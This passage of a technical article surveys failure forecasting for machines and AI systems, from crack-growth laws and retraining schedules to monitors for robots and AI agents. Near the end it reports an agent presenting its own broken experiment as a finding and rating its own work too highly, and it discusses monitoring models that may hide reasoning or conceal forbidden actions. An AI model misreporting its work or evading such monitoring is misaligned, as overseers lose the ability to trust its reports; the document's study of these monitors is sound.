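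US law offers a way to shorten repairs. FDA slides explain that under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan of future changes to a device. Changes that follow the plan do not need a supplemental application. If the plan covers retraining, the manufacturer can start using a repaired model sooner, so the alarm does not have to come as early.

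## Forecasting the time left before failure

An audit can show that the hospital's classifier is getting worse. To plan a repair that takes 30 days, the hospital also needs to know how soon the classifier will fail. Engineers make such forecasts for aircraft parts, pumps and batteries. They do it best when a physical law describes how the damage grows, as with a crack in metal.

### A crack that follows a law

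Every time a load pulls on a cracked part and then eases, the crack gets slightly longer. Paris's law, which the engineer Paul Paris proposed in the early 1960s, gives the growth per load cycle:

da/dN = C × (ΔK)^m, with ΔK = Y × Δσ × √(πa)

Here a is the length of the crack and N is the number of load cycles. Engineers measure C and m for each material in the laboratory. ΔK describes how hard each cycle pulls on the tip of the crack. It depends on the stress range Δσ, which is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, and on a factor Y for the geometry.

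Suppose m is 3, C is 10⁻¹¹ (with a in metres and ΔK in MPa√m), the stress range is 100 MPa and Y is 1. Then:

da/dN = 10⁻¹¹ × 100³ × π^1.5 × a^1.5 = 5.568 × 10⁻⁵ × a^1.5

To find the number of cycles left, engineers invert this rate and integrate from the present length a₀ to the critical length a_c, at which the part breaks:

N = ∫ da / (5.568 × 10⁻⁵ × a^1.5) = (2 / 5.568 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c)

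With a critical length of 25 mm, a 1 mm crack has about 909,000 cycles left before failure and a 4 mm crack about 341,000. The 1 mm crack therefore takes more than 60% of its remaining cycles to grow to 4 mm, and the rest to grow the other 21 mm.

Measurements alone would not give this forecast. At 4 mm, the crack grows by about 14 millionths of a millimetre per cycle. If we assumed that this rate would continue, we would predict 1.49 million more cycles, over four times too many.

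The formula also shows which errors matter. If the stress range is 10% higher than expected, the remaining life falls by a quarter. If an inspector can measure the 4 mm crack only to within half a millimetre, the forecast could be anywhere from 308,000 to 380,000 cycles. Doubling the critical length to 50 mm would add only about 66,000 cycles to the life of the 4 mm crack, because a crack that long grows so fast.

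### Learning from past failures

Few machines have a law as simple as this one, so engineers often fit a model to run-to-failure data, sensor readings from similar machines that ran until they broke. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) divides these models into two kinds. Direct models predict remaining life straight from the readings. Indirect models first combine the readings into a health indicator, then extrapolate it to a failure threshold. An indirect model is easier to interpret, but a badly chosen indicator or threshold will distort its forecast.

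Some models combine data with physics. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a literature review, describes one for hydraulic pumps. The model contains wear equations for three pairs of rubbing parts, and training adjusts the constants in these equations together with the weights of a neural network. The network predicts how much oil leaks back through the pump, and the remaining life is the time until this leakage exceeds a limit.

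Run-to-failure data are expensive, and most operators repair a machine before it breaks. Yan and colleagues get round part of this problem with a simple fact about any machine that is still running:

remaining life now = 1 step + expected remaining life at the next step

A model can learn from this relation using any two consecutive readings, even if nobody saw the machine fail. On a simulation and on NASA's jet engine benchmark, this method predicted better than ordinary training on complete histories, especially when few complete histories were available. The training data still needs to include some failures, because otherwise the model can't learn where the countdown ends.

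### Scoring a forecast

A forecast also needs a margin of error. Goebel, Saxena and colleagues (2011), in *Prognostic Performance Metrics*, give the example of a part with an estimated five hours left. The operator has time to plan if the margin is one hour, but has to act immediately if it is five.

Average errors can be misleading. *Operational Prognostic Model Evaluation* (Prakash, Vuckovic and Amin, 2023), a paper from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, points out that the mean absolute error gives too much weight to forecasts made while a part is still healthy, when a mistake of ten days hardly matters. A percentage error gives more weight to forecasts made near failure, but it becomes enormous as the true remaining life approaches zero.

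Goebel and colleagues describe two measures designed for prognostics. The prognostic horizon is the time between the first acceptable forecast and the actual failure:

prognostic horizon = failure time − time of first acceptable forecast

A forecast is acceptable if its error is at most a chosen fraction α of the part's total life. For the hospital's classifier, which fails on day 105, an α of 10% allows an error of 10.5 days. If the first acceptable forecast comes on day 70, the horizon is 35 days, which is just long enough for the repair. A lucky guess on day 20 would also count under this definition, so a careful engineer would check that later forecasts stay within the limits.

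Alpha-lambda accuracy tests the forecast at a set moment, a fraction λ of the way from the first forecast to the failure. The predicted remaining life r has to be within a fraction α of the true remaining life r*:

(1 − α) r* ≤ r ≤ (1 + α) r*

The permitted error therefore shrinks as the failure approaches. Suppose the hospital starts forecasting on day 35, with λ = 0.5 and α = 20%. The test then falls on day 70, when the classifier has 35 days left, so the forecast must be between 28 and 42 days.

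The hospital could make this forecast by fitting a straight line to its weekly audit results and extending the line to 8%. With 500 audit labels a day, the forecast on day 70 would pass the test only about one time in three. With 50 labels a day, it would pass about one time in nine. About one time in thirteen, the line fitted with 50 labels a day would slope downwards and predict no failure. These odds assume that the decline is linear. Predicting the date of a failure takes far more labels than detecting a decline, for which 500 a day would usually be enough by about day 67.

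### What maintenance does to the data

Engineers can calculate either measure only once they know when the part failed. If they act on a forecast and replace the part, they never find out whether the forecast was right. Goebel and colleagues note that some call this the "paradox of prognostics". Maintenance can also change how the machine wears afterwards. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020), another review, found little or no work on modelling that effect.

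A learned model that judges a machine's health can stop working after the machine is repaired. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) describes a classifier that used sensor readings to detect damage in a hydraulic actuator, a device that moves machinery using fluid pressure. The classifier was 98% accurate on the actuator it was trained on, but only slightly better than guessing after technicians took that actuator apart and rebuilt it. Transfer learning, which adapts an old model with some new data, brought accuracy back to almost 90%.

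Readings from the healthy actuator looked much the same before and after the rebuild, but those from the damaged actuator became more spread out. So someone who checked the rebuilt machine while it was healthy might have seen no reason to distrust the classifier. Cody and colleagues suggest designing rebuild procedures that change the readings less, instead of relying only on better algorithms.

### How a learned system compares with a crack

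Engineers can forecast when the crack will break the part because they understand the mechanism, can measure an indicator that moves steadily in one direction, know the crack length at which the part breaks, have broken many similar parts, and can predict the future load. A learned system meets only some of these conditions.

Setting a failure threshold is the easiest step, because the hospital can choose one, such as 8%. But a clear threshold does not make the failure predictable. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tested a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile network. The model met its accuracy targets in two of three test periods, which started a month apart. By the second period, the share of its warnings that were correct had already fallen sharply, and indicators of input drift did not explain why.

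The mechanism is harder to establish for classifiers. An engineer can measure C and m in a laboratory and apply them to other parts made of the same alloy, but nobody has found similar constants for how classifiers decline. In the experiment by Vela and colleagues, the same mild drift ruined a neural network and left a linear model unharmed. *LAVA* (2024) describes a model that predicts how long virtual machines will run in a data centre. Its accuracy fell over time because new kinds of work arrived and old kinds changed. Knowing these causes helps engineers fix the model, but not predict how fast its accuracy will fall.

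Some learned systems decline steadily. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a language model trained once on news summaries, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The gap between them widened over time, and the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 30% higher on later months. Other systems decline less regularly. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues report that the error of one server forecast at the bank ING jumped between weeks 20 and 25, after months in which a trend line would have shown no sign of the jump.

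Failure data is easier to collect for learned systems than for machines. After the hospital replaces its classifier, it can keep running the old one on new images without showing anyone the answers. It can check those answers against the same audit labels it uses for the new classifier, and so find out when the old one would have failed. This avoids the paradox of prognostics with little extra work. The hospital can also train classifiers on old data and test them on later data, if it has kept the images and labels.

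The last condition is that the load must be predictable. For a classifier, the load is its future inputs. A hospital knows when its new scanners will arrive, but not when the next outbreak will start.

### Predicting an intrusion detector's score

A few researchers have tried to apply prognostics directly to learned systems. In *PHM-Based Modeling for Cyberattack Classifier Performance*, Silva (2024) studied a neural network trained on ten classes from a public dataset to detect attacks in network traffic. Silva repeatedly tested the network on fresh data that also included five kinds of attack absent from the training data, and recorded its F1 score each time.

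The idea was to predict this score from how unfamiliar the traffic was. Silva used three measures: the straight-line distance from new samples to the nearest known class, a similar measure based on angles, and how spread out each class became when the new samples joined it. The best model was a regression on these measures and their products:

F1(i) = β₀ + Σ_j β_j X_j(i) + Σ_{j<k} β_jk X_j(i) X_k(i)

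Here i is the time interval, X_j(i) is distance measure j in that interval, and the β values are constants fitted to the data. The model's typical error on data it had not been fitted to was 0.049 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Its 95% interval contained 26 of the 27 data points.

Those figures make the method look better than it is. Silva used 80% of the points to fit the model, which left only five or six to test it. The model also uses the distances from interval i to predict the score in the same interval, so it estimates the detector's current performance, as the label-free methods described earlier do. Forecasting the score would require first forecasting the distances, which depend on what attackers do next.

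Silva also tested a model that did look ahead, using scores and distances from the previous three intervals. Its error was 0.051, almost as low, though with so few test points the difference means little. The data came from planned experiments rather than a detector in service, and the warning threshold was still hypothetical.

### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast future accuracy in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. Their method, UPF, compares the expected cost of keeping the current model with the cost of retraining it, but does not try to predict a failure date.

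Everything depends on one ratio:

R = cost of retraining / (cost of one error × predictions per period)

total cost = R × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

Suppose the hospital reviews its classifier every month and retraining costs as much as 1,500 wrong readings. The classifier reads about 30,000 images a month, so R is 1,500/30,000, or 0.05. Retraining is worthwhile if the reductions in each coming month's error rate add up to more than five percentage points, as they would if the rate were one point lower in each of the next six months.

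UPF works as follows:

1. Collect the models from past periods and measure the error of each one on the data from its own period and every later one.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error from the model's training date, the test date, the gap between them and a summary of how the data have shifted.
3. Use the regression to predict the errors of the present model and of possible future models, with a range of uncertainty for each.
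4. Work out the range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the present model. Choose the option whose cost is lower at the 95th percentile, which means the option with the less bad outcome if things go badly.

The third step includes models that do not exist yet, because the value of retraining today depends on how well the new model will last.

The main experiments used about seven past periods to fit the regression, and Regol and colleagues report good results with fewer. They chose a regression instead of a neural network because they expect most organisations to have no more than 10 to 20 past models. A hospital that retrains once a year would take years to accumulate seven models, unless it had kept enough labelled images to train them retrospectively.

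Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two synthetic datasets. The table gives the total cost, summed over a range of values of R. Lower is better, and perfect foresight is the cost of the best possible schedule for someone who knew all the future error rates:

| Dataset | UPF | Best other method | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.230 |
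| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.737 | 2.497 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.317 |
| Synthetic, covariate shift | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.372 |
| Synthetic, concept shift | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.063 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. CARA, an earlier cost-aware method, did slightly better on flight delays. UPF cut the cost by 18% on the wildlife photographs, 8% on the synthetic concept shift, 5% on electricity prices, and less than 1% on the other three datasets where it did best.

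UPF also retrained less often than the best schedule when the retraining cost was low. On electricity prices with R at 0.1, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83% accuracy, while UPF retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%. UPF still did better than the other methods. Methods that retrain whenever they detect a shift cannot take the retraining cost into account, so they did worst when it was high.

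### Retraining before the error rises

A newer method, PILOT, looks only a few days ahead. It determines when to retrain models that forecast quantities such as electricity use, traffic and exchange rates. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2027) presents the method, and was released in September 2026 for a conference the following February.

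These models have an advantage over the hospital's classifier because the right answer always arrives by itself. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity use can be checked the day after. PILOT uses these checks to learn what the errors look like just before they get worse:

1. Run a fixed forecasting model on past data and record its errors.
2. At each time t, subtract the average squared error of the previous 48 hours from that of the next 48 hours. A positive result means that the model was about to get worse.
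3. Train a small neural network to predict this difference from the errors known at time t.
4. In service, retrain the forecasting model when the network's output is more than one standard deviation above its running average, but at most once every 100 hours.

Kwak and colleagues compared PILOT with six other policies, including UPF and never retraining, on eight datasets and three kinds of forecasting model. PILOT had the best average rank for each kind of model, though for one kind its advantage over four of the six policies could have been due to chance.

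Kwak and colleagues then checked whether each policy retrained at the right time. In 71% of the cases where PILOT triggered retraining, the error of an unchanged model was about to rise, compared with 48% for retraining at fixed intervals and 44% for UPF. They had to adapt UPF from classification to forecasting, so its result may understate how well it can perform. However, PILOT responded to only 47% of the separate episodes of rising error, while a drift detector that retrained more often caught 57%.

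Good timing mattered more than the number of retrainings. With one kind of model, Kwak and colleagues spread the same number of retrainings evenly over time, and the results were worse than PILOT's on seven of the eight datasets and worse than never retraining on four of them.

PILOT predicts whether errors will rise in the next two days, not when they will pass a limit. Kwak and colleagues warn that its fixed 48-hour windows may make it slow to respond to abrupt drops in performance. Two days' warning would be too short for a hospital whose repair takes 30 days, even if every prediction were right.

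### Signals of a tipping point

All these methods need data on how earlier models declined. Some scientists have looked for warning signs that would work in any system that can change abruptly, without needing such data. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, suggested that ecosystems, financial markets and the climate might show the same signs as they approach a tipping point.

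The theory concerns systems that return to a stable state after a disturbance. As the tipping point approaches, the pull back towards that state weakens and recovery takes longer, which researchers call critical slowing down. A simple model shows what this does to measurements:

x_{t+1} = φ x_t + noise

variance of x = (variance of the noise) / (1 − φ²)

Here x is the distance from the stable state, and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step. φ also equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the next. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. Someone who sees both variance and autocorrelation rise could therefore suspect that a tipping point is near, even without knowing its cause.

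*Learning from the past* (2024) reports that researchers have since found such rises before transitions in hearts, ecosystems, the climate and engineered systems, but that many limitations have also emerged. Gsell (2016) tested four common indicators on long-term records from five freshwater ecosystems. In some cases, an indicator gave a warning several years ahead, but the indicators often disagreed. Choosing what to measure also required knowing what drove the transition, which removes much of the appeal of a general signal. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

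Variance and autocorrelation do not always rise before a transition. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, showed that both can fall if the pull towards the stable state gets stronger while the range of states it covers shrinks. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) found that, in a model of cloud cover, autocorrelation showed no rising trend before the tipping point and variance rose in only one of the variables.

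The theory does not fit a fixed classifier, because nothing pulls its error rate back to 5% after a bad week, so there is no recovery to slow down. Variance and autocorrelation can still rise for other reasons. If the error rate goes from 5% to 8%, the variance of the daily number of errors increases by about 55% from chance alone, and any slow trend makes neighbouring readings more alike. In both cases, the hospital would learn more from the error rate itself. A flu season could also cause a false alarm by producing the same signs and then passing.

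### Warnings of collapse during training

The theory is more plausible for models that are still training, because each update affects the next, but even then the slowing may not occur. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) studies mathematical models in which feedback makes outputs less and less varied. It proves that this collapse is a first-order transition, or an abrupt jump, and associates critical slowing down with smoother, second-order transitions. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) also found a sharp change in image models trained repeatedly on their own output. Their accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing.

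Direct tests of rising variance and autocorrelation on learned systems are hard to find, but other signals have given warnings. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language models on tasks, with extra reward for correctly predicting what would happen next. Some runs collapsed because the models learned to make events predictable instead of doing the task. The researchers devised an alarm that goes off when the model's outputs have become less varied, its predictions score at least 0.95, and its attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length.

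The researchers set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then tested the rule on three others. It gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 training steps before the collapse, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Three collapses are too few to establish a reliable lead time, and these three varied widely. The researchers wrongly expected the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, to last longest. It collapsed at step 65, while one with 4 billion lasted until step 85.

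Practitioners report similar lead times. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises engineers to watch for a steady fall in the variety of a model's outputs and for rewards that become nearly identical across attempts. According to the guide, these signs typically appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly drops, but this range is a rule of thumb from experience.

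Sudden improvements can have precursors too. In grokking, a network that has long failed on new examples abruptly learns to handle them. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. This measure jumped before the improvement in 11 of 13 runs. With the slowest learning rate, the jump came less than 3% of the way to grokking. Twelve of the 13 runs grokked, so they could barely show how often the signal gives a false alarm.

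## Warnings during a single task: robots and AI agents

Robots and AI agents can give warning of a failure within a single task, because they work in many steps. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Suppose an agent that books train tickets picks the wrong date at step 4 and pays at step 12. Between those steps, the mistake is visible but nobody has lost any money. An X-ray classifier gives its whole answer at once, so it has no such period. Engineers can forecast its decline, but that takes weeks of data, and even then the date is uncertain.

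### Detections, false stops and lead time

In this example, the functional failure is the payment, and the P-F interval runs from step 4 to step 12. An alarm at step 6 has a lead time of six steps. A monitor's detection rate is the share of failing runs in which it raises an alarm, and its false stop rate is the share of otherwise successful runs that it interrupts.

Papers often report detection time, counted from the start of the run, instead of lead time. An alarm at second 8 is useful if the robot drops a cup at second 12, but not if it dropped the cup at second 7.

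Another common figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that the monitor leaves alone. Two very different monitors can have the same balanced accuracy. If 100 of a robot's 1,000 runs fail, a monitor that catches 57 of the failures and stops 45 successful runs has a balanced accuracy of 76%, and so does one that catches 76 failures and stops 216 successful runs.

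### Learning what success looks like

A robot can drop, tilt or misplace an object in more ways than anyone can list. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore designed FAIL-Detect, which they describe in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, to learn only from successful runs. Their best version trains a network f to turn the robot's observations into random noise centred on zero. At each moment it calculates:

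Z = O + f(O, 0)

score = ‖Z‖²

O is a list of numbers describing the latest camera images and joint positions. If O resembles the observations from successful runs, Z looks like ordinary noise. Otherwise, Z tends to be further from zero, which raises the score.

A normal score while the robot is grasping an object may be abnormal while it is carrying one, so FAIL-Detect uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that varies over time:

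1. Record the scores from many successful runs and split the runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, calculate the average score μ_t at each time step t, and a measure s_t of how far the scores usually stray from it.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value that (score − μ_t) / s_t reaches at any step.
4. Choose h so that 95% of these largest values fall below it. The threshold at step t is μ_t + h × s_t.

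Suppose h is 1.5. If scores during the grasp average 6 with a spread of 2, the threshold there is 9. If scores during the carry average 2 with a spread of 0.5, the threshold there is 2.75. A score of 5 is then normal during the grasp but raises an alarm during the carry. A constant threshold of 9 would miss the problem in the carry. Because the third step uses the highest point of each run, the 5% limit on false stops applies to the whole run, however many times the monitor checks.

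Xu and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, including putting a square nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two robot arms. With their main type of robot controller, they used 1,000 test runs of each task under normal conditions and 2,000 in which the camera moved up 10 cm partway through. They also tested a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, with at most 50 runs per setting. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use whichever of several scores did best in each case, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do slightly worse.

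In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, the alarm came as the nut slipped from the gripper, as the arms dropped the hammer, or as a fold failed. Such an alarm gives no advance warning of the failure. It is useful if the robot can pick the nut up again, but too late if the robot has dropped a glass.

Whether an alarm comes in time can depend on the choice of threshold. An earlier method, STAC, measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree. With a constant threshold on the nut task, its average detection time was step 352, while successful runs took only 151 steps on average. A time-varying threshold reduced the average detection time to step 119 and raised weighted accuracy from 0.38 to 0.76. But on a task with a drinks can and the moved camera, the same change moved detection from step 386 to step 208, still after the usual finish at step 116, and weighted accuracy fell from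 0.26 to 0.05.

New conditions also cause false stops. When the real robot started with a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour, thresholds set from ordinary runs sometimes stopped nearly every successful run. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first. FAIL-Detect's scores use only the last two observations, so a robot that keeps missing the same object might look normal at every moment.

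### Reading a robot's internal features

A general-purpose robot will often meet new tasks and sometimes do them well, so treating everything unfamiliar as a failure is unsuitable. Many such robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed 80% to 90% of the time on tasks from their training, but 30% to 60% on new ones.

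The SAFE detector learns from both successful and failed runs on many tasks. It reads the features in the model's last layer, which summarise what the model has computed before it outputs a movement. One version calculates:

s_t = Σ_{τ ≤ t} σ(g(e_τ))

Here e_τ is the list of features at step τ, g is a small network, and σ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this running total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. It requires only a label for how each run ended, not for when it started to go wrong. Because the total can only grow, the detector needs a time-varying threshold like FAIL-Detect's.

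The table shows the AUROC of this version in simulation and that of the best rival method on new tasks:

| Robot model and test set | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Best rival, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.747 |

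The LIBERO tests used ten tasks with 50 runs each, and the SimplerEnv tests used eight tasks with 100 runs each. The two methods that outperformed SAFE had to sample ten plans at every step, which slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2. SAFE added less than 1% to the computing time.

Results were much worse on a real robot arm. The researchers gave it 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. No detector had an AUROC above 0.64 on new tasks. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

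People also watched recordings of failed runs and marked when each one went wrong. In simulation, SAFE could detect failures early in a run, potentially before the marked time. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped. The marked times are uncertain, because a robot that keeps missing an object may still succeed, and nobody can say exactly which miss was the failure.

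LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would separate the two groups. The researchers avoided this by scoring all runs of a task at the same length. They could not fully solve the problem of false stops on new tasks. On three of the five test sets, the rate of false stops exceeded the limit that the threshold was supposed to guarantee, because the threshold was set using familiar tasks.

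### Predicting the next camera image

A world model predicts what a robot's cameras and sensors will record next. If it is trained only on normal runs, its predictions should become less certain or less accurate when something unusual happens.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built such a monitor for robots with two arms. They tested it first on Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They trained the model on 1,028 normal runs and tested the monitor on 512 normal runs and 2,048 failures. They caused the failures by changing the block's colour to orange or green, halving its friction, or removing the friction. The monitor's uncertainty was generally higher in the altered runs. The researchers also collected data from real robots handling cables in a data centre. Overall,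 their monitor's failure detection rate was 3.8% better than that of the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters.

The Push-T test resembles OOD detection more than early warning. Every failure came with an artificial change that the monitor could detect directly, but a robot can also fail with an ordinary block. The monitor also classifies each run by its highest smoothed score, so the detection rate does not show whether the alarm came before the robot lost control of the block.

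In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) did measure timing. They trained one world model on videos of a robot successfully reading pressure gauges and another on videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden needle. The monitor labels a new video a success if it fits only the first model, a known failure if it fits only the second, and an anomaly if it fits neither, as with glare or blur.

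The test set had 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies, in videos of about ten seconds each. The table gives the results for the most reliable score, the gap between the predicted and the actual next frame. The 90% threshold is the level that 90% of the calibration videos stay below:

| Type of video | Correct at the 90% threshold | Correct at the 95% threshold | Seconds before a human observer, at 95% |
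|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 91% | 76% | 3.5 |
| Known failure | 92% | 89% | 3.4 |
| Anomaly | 91% | 77% | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The headline accuracy of over 90% therefore comes from a different threshold than the times. A score based on Mahalanobis distance gave a warning six to nine seconds before the observer did, which in a ten-second video means it triggered almost immediately. Ho and colleagues distrust it because it was prone to overfitting. Even a warning that precedes the observer's may come after the failure, since a needle may be hidden for some time before anybody notices.

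The system lost its lead time when it ran on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. Each classification took about three minutes, mainly because of delays in sending data to another computer. This was acceptable for gauges, which the robot could visit again, but too slow to prevent a failure three seconds away.

### Signs of trouble in an agent's transcript

An AI agent's transcript, which records its written reasoning, its actions and their results, is the equivalent of the camera feed. Longer transcripts leave more room for mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot undo errors, it will complete a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. A longer history can also make each step less reliable. In the experiment on conversation history described earlier, older language models became less accurate within 20 turns. But agents can often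 correct their mistakes, so a task may still succeed after a wrong step.

Some warning signs are easy to describe. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a language model monitors an agent doing simulated household tasks. The monitor is instructed to raise an alarm if the agent is stuck in a loop, handles the wrong object, repeats failed actions or reaches an impossible state, and to keep watching if the agent is making progress. An agent that confidently buys a ticket for the wrong date would show only one of these signs, handling the wrong object.

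To train a monitor on past transcripts, developers must decide which steps should count as warnings. If they label every step of a failed run "failing", the monitor learns that the ticket agent was already failing at step 1, when it had done nothing wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead finds the first critical error that the agent never corrected, then labels the steps before it as healthy and the steps after it as leading to failure.

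*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) summarises several recent monitors. Cho and colleagues' monitor had an AUROC of 0.941 on telecoms customer-service tasks and 0.799 on transcripts from SWE-agent, a programming agent. It had the full transcripts, so these figures measure how well it detects failure after a run has ended. Other monitors work on partial transcripts. Shi and colleagues' monitor cut steps by 13% to 26%. Wang and colleagues' monitor, which restarts unpromising runs, cut tokens by 15% to 20% with a false stop rate of 5%.

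The same paper addresses whether such monitors detect failing runs or merely hard tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and succeeds at 90, then attempts 100 hard ones and succeeds at 10. A monitor that flags every hard task, regardless of what the agent does, will flag 90 of the 100 failures and only 10 of the 100 successes, for an AUROC of 0.90. If the agent attempts one of these tasks many times, the same monitor will flag either every attempt or none, so its AUROC will be 0.5.

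Before the agent starts, a user can find out whether a task is hard and use that to decide whether to give it to a person. But restarting the agent after an alarm is useful only if something went wrong in that particular attempt. Wang and colleagues therefore train their monitor on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task.

### Can a monitor tell from the first steps?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how early a warning can come. *Last Step Matters* tracked uncertainty in agents that do long research tasks. In runs that ended with a correct answer, confidence at the last step was 15 percentage points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, it was 6 points lower. Before the end, uncertainty predicted the outcome poorly. One reason is that an agent may be rightly unsure of a line of research, abandon it and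 then find the answer elsewhere.

By contrast, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from the first round of interaction. They used probes, simple linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Their system checks a probe's prediction at each early round and stops runs that are predicted to fail. The user sets the share of would-be successful runs that must survive all the checks. If that target were 90% and five independent checks split the permitted losses equally, each check would have to let through about 98% of those runs. The system instead divides the losses unevenly between rounds to save as much computing as possible. At the 90% target, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best method with a single check.

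The studies used different tasks and signals, which may explain the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues tested simulated shopping and a crafting game, where the agent may see early whether it can do the task. Internal activity may also contain information that confidence scores miss. But a prediction after one round can hardly depend on mistakes made in later rounds, so the probes may partly measure how hard the task is. Such a prediction is enough to save computation, but a user who wants to catch the wrong train date at step 4 needs a monitor that responds to what happens during the run.

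### Many runs as a health indicator

The alarms from single tasks can also show whether an agent is getting worse over weeks. Suppose the ticket agent averages 12 steps per booking, with a standard deviation of 4, and handles 100 bookings a week. Chance moves the weekly average by only about 0.4 steps. A rise in that average to 14 steps would stand out in the first week, even if nobody checked whether the tickets were right. The owner could track repeated actions and false starts in the same way.

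Such a rise, like a rising flag rate, is only a reason to check accuracy, because customers may have started asking for more complicated journeys. Comparing bookings for the same journey would help rule this out.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Written reasoning may become less useful as a source of warnings, because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, is working more on monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

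Anthropic already builds production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary safeguard. The team is mainly concerned with unwanted behaviour, such as a model covering up actions it was not allowed to take. Misreading a date involves no concealment, and the model's internal activity may look the same as when it reads the date correctly. The best evidence on monitoring a model's competence therefore comes from detectors such as SAFE and the probes of Ruan and colleagues.

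Like OOD detectors, these detectors depend on a particular model. SAFE needed separate detectors for two versions of the same robot model because their internal features differed. Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot see its internal activity, so they have to rely on the transcript or the provider's monitors.

### Asking the agent

The simplest monitor would be the agent itself, if it could recognise when its work was going wrong. The research group Epoch AI tested this indirectly by giving models tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one case in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do.

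The agent misread the warning in its own results. A simple outside check, such as an alarm when more than 5% of answers are empty, would have caught the problem during the experiment. This check would not have required access to the agent's internal activity or a judgement about the quality of its report.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports later tests in which none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. An agent with this bias will tend to approve its own flawed report and stop working on it. Its approval is weak evidence that the task has succeeded, so the owner needs another check, such as a test with a known answer or a human reviewer.

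A biased self-assessment can still help if it ranks good work above bad, as the overconfident mathematical forecasts of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did to some extent. The owner can then have people grade a sample of the agent's reports, use the grades to set a cut-off, and send everything below it to a reviewer. The method fails when the agent rates its bad work as highly as its good work, as GPT-6 Astra did with the missing answers.

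## Designing a system to warn and testing that it does

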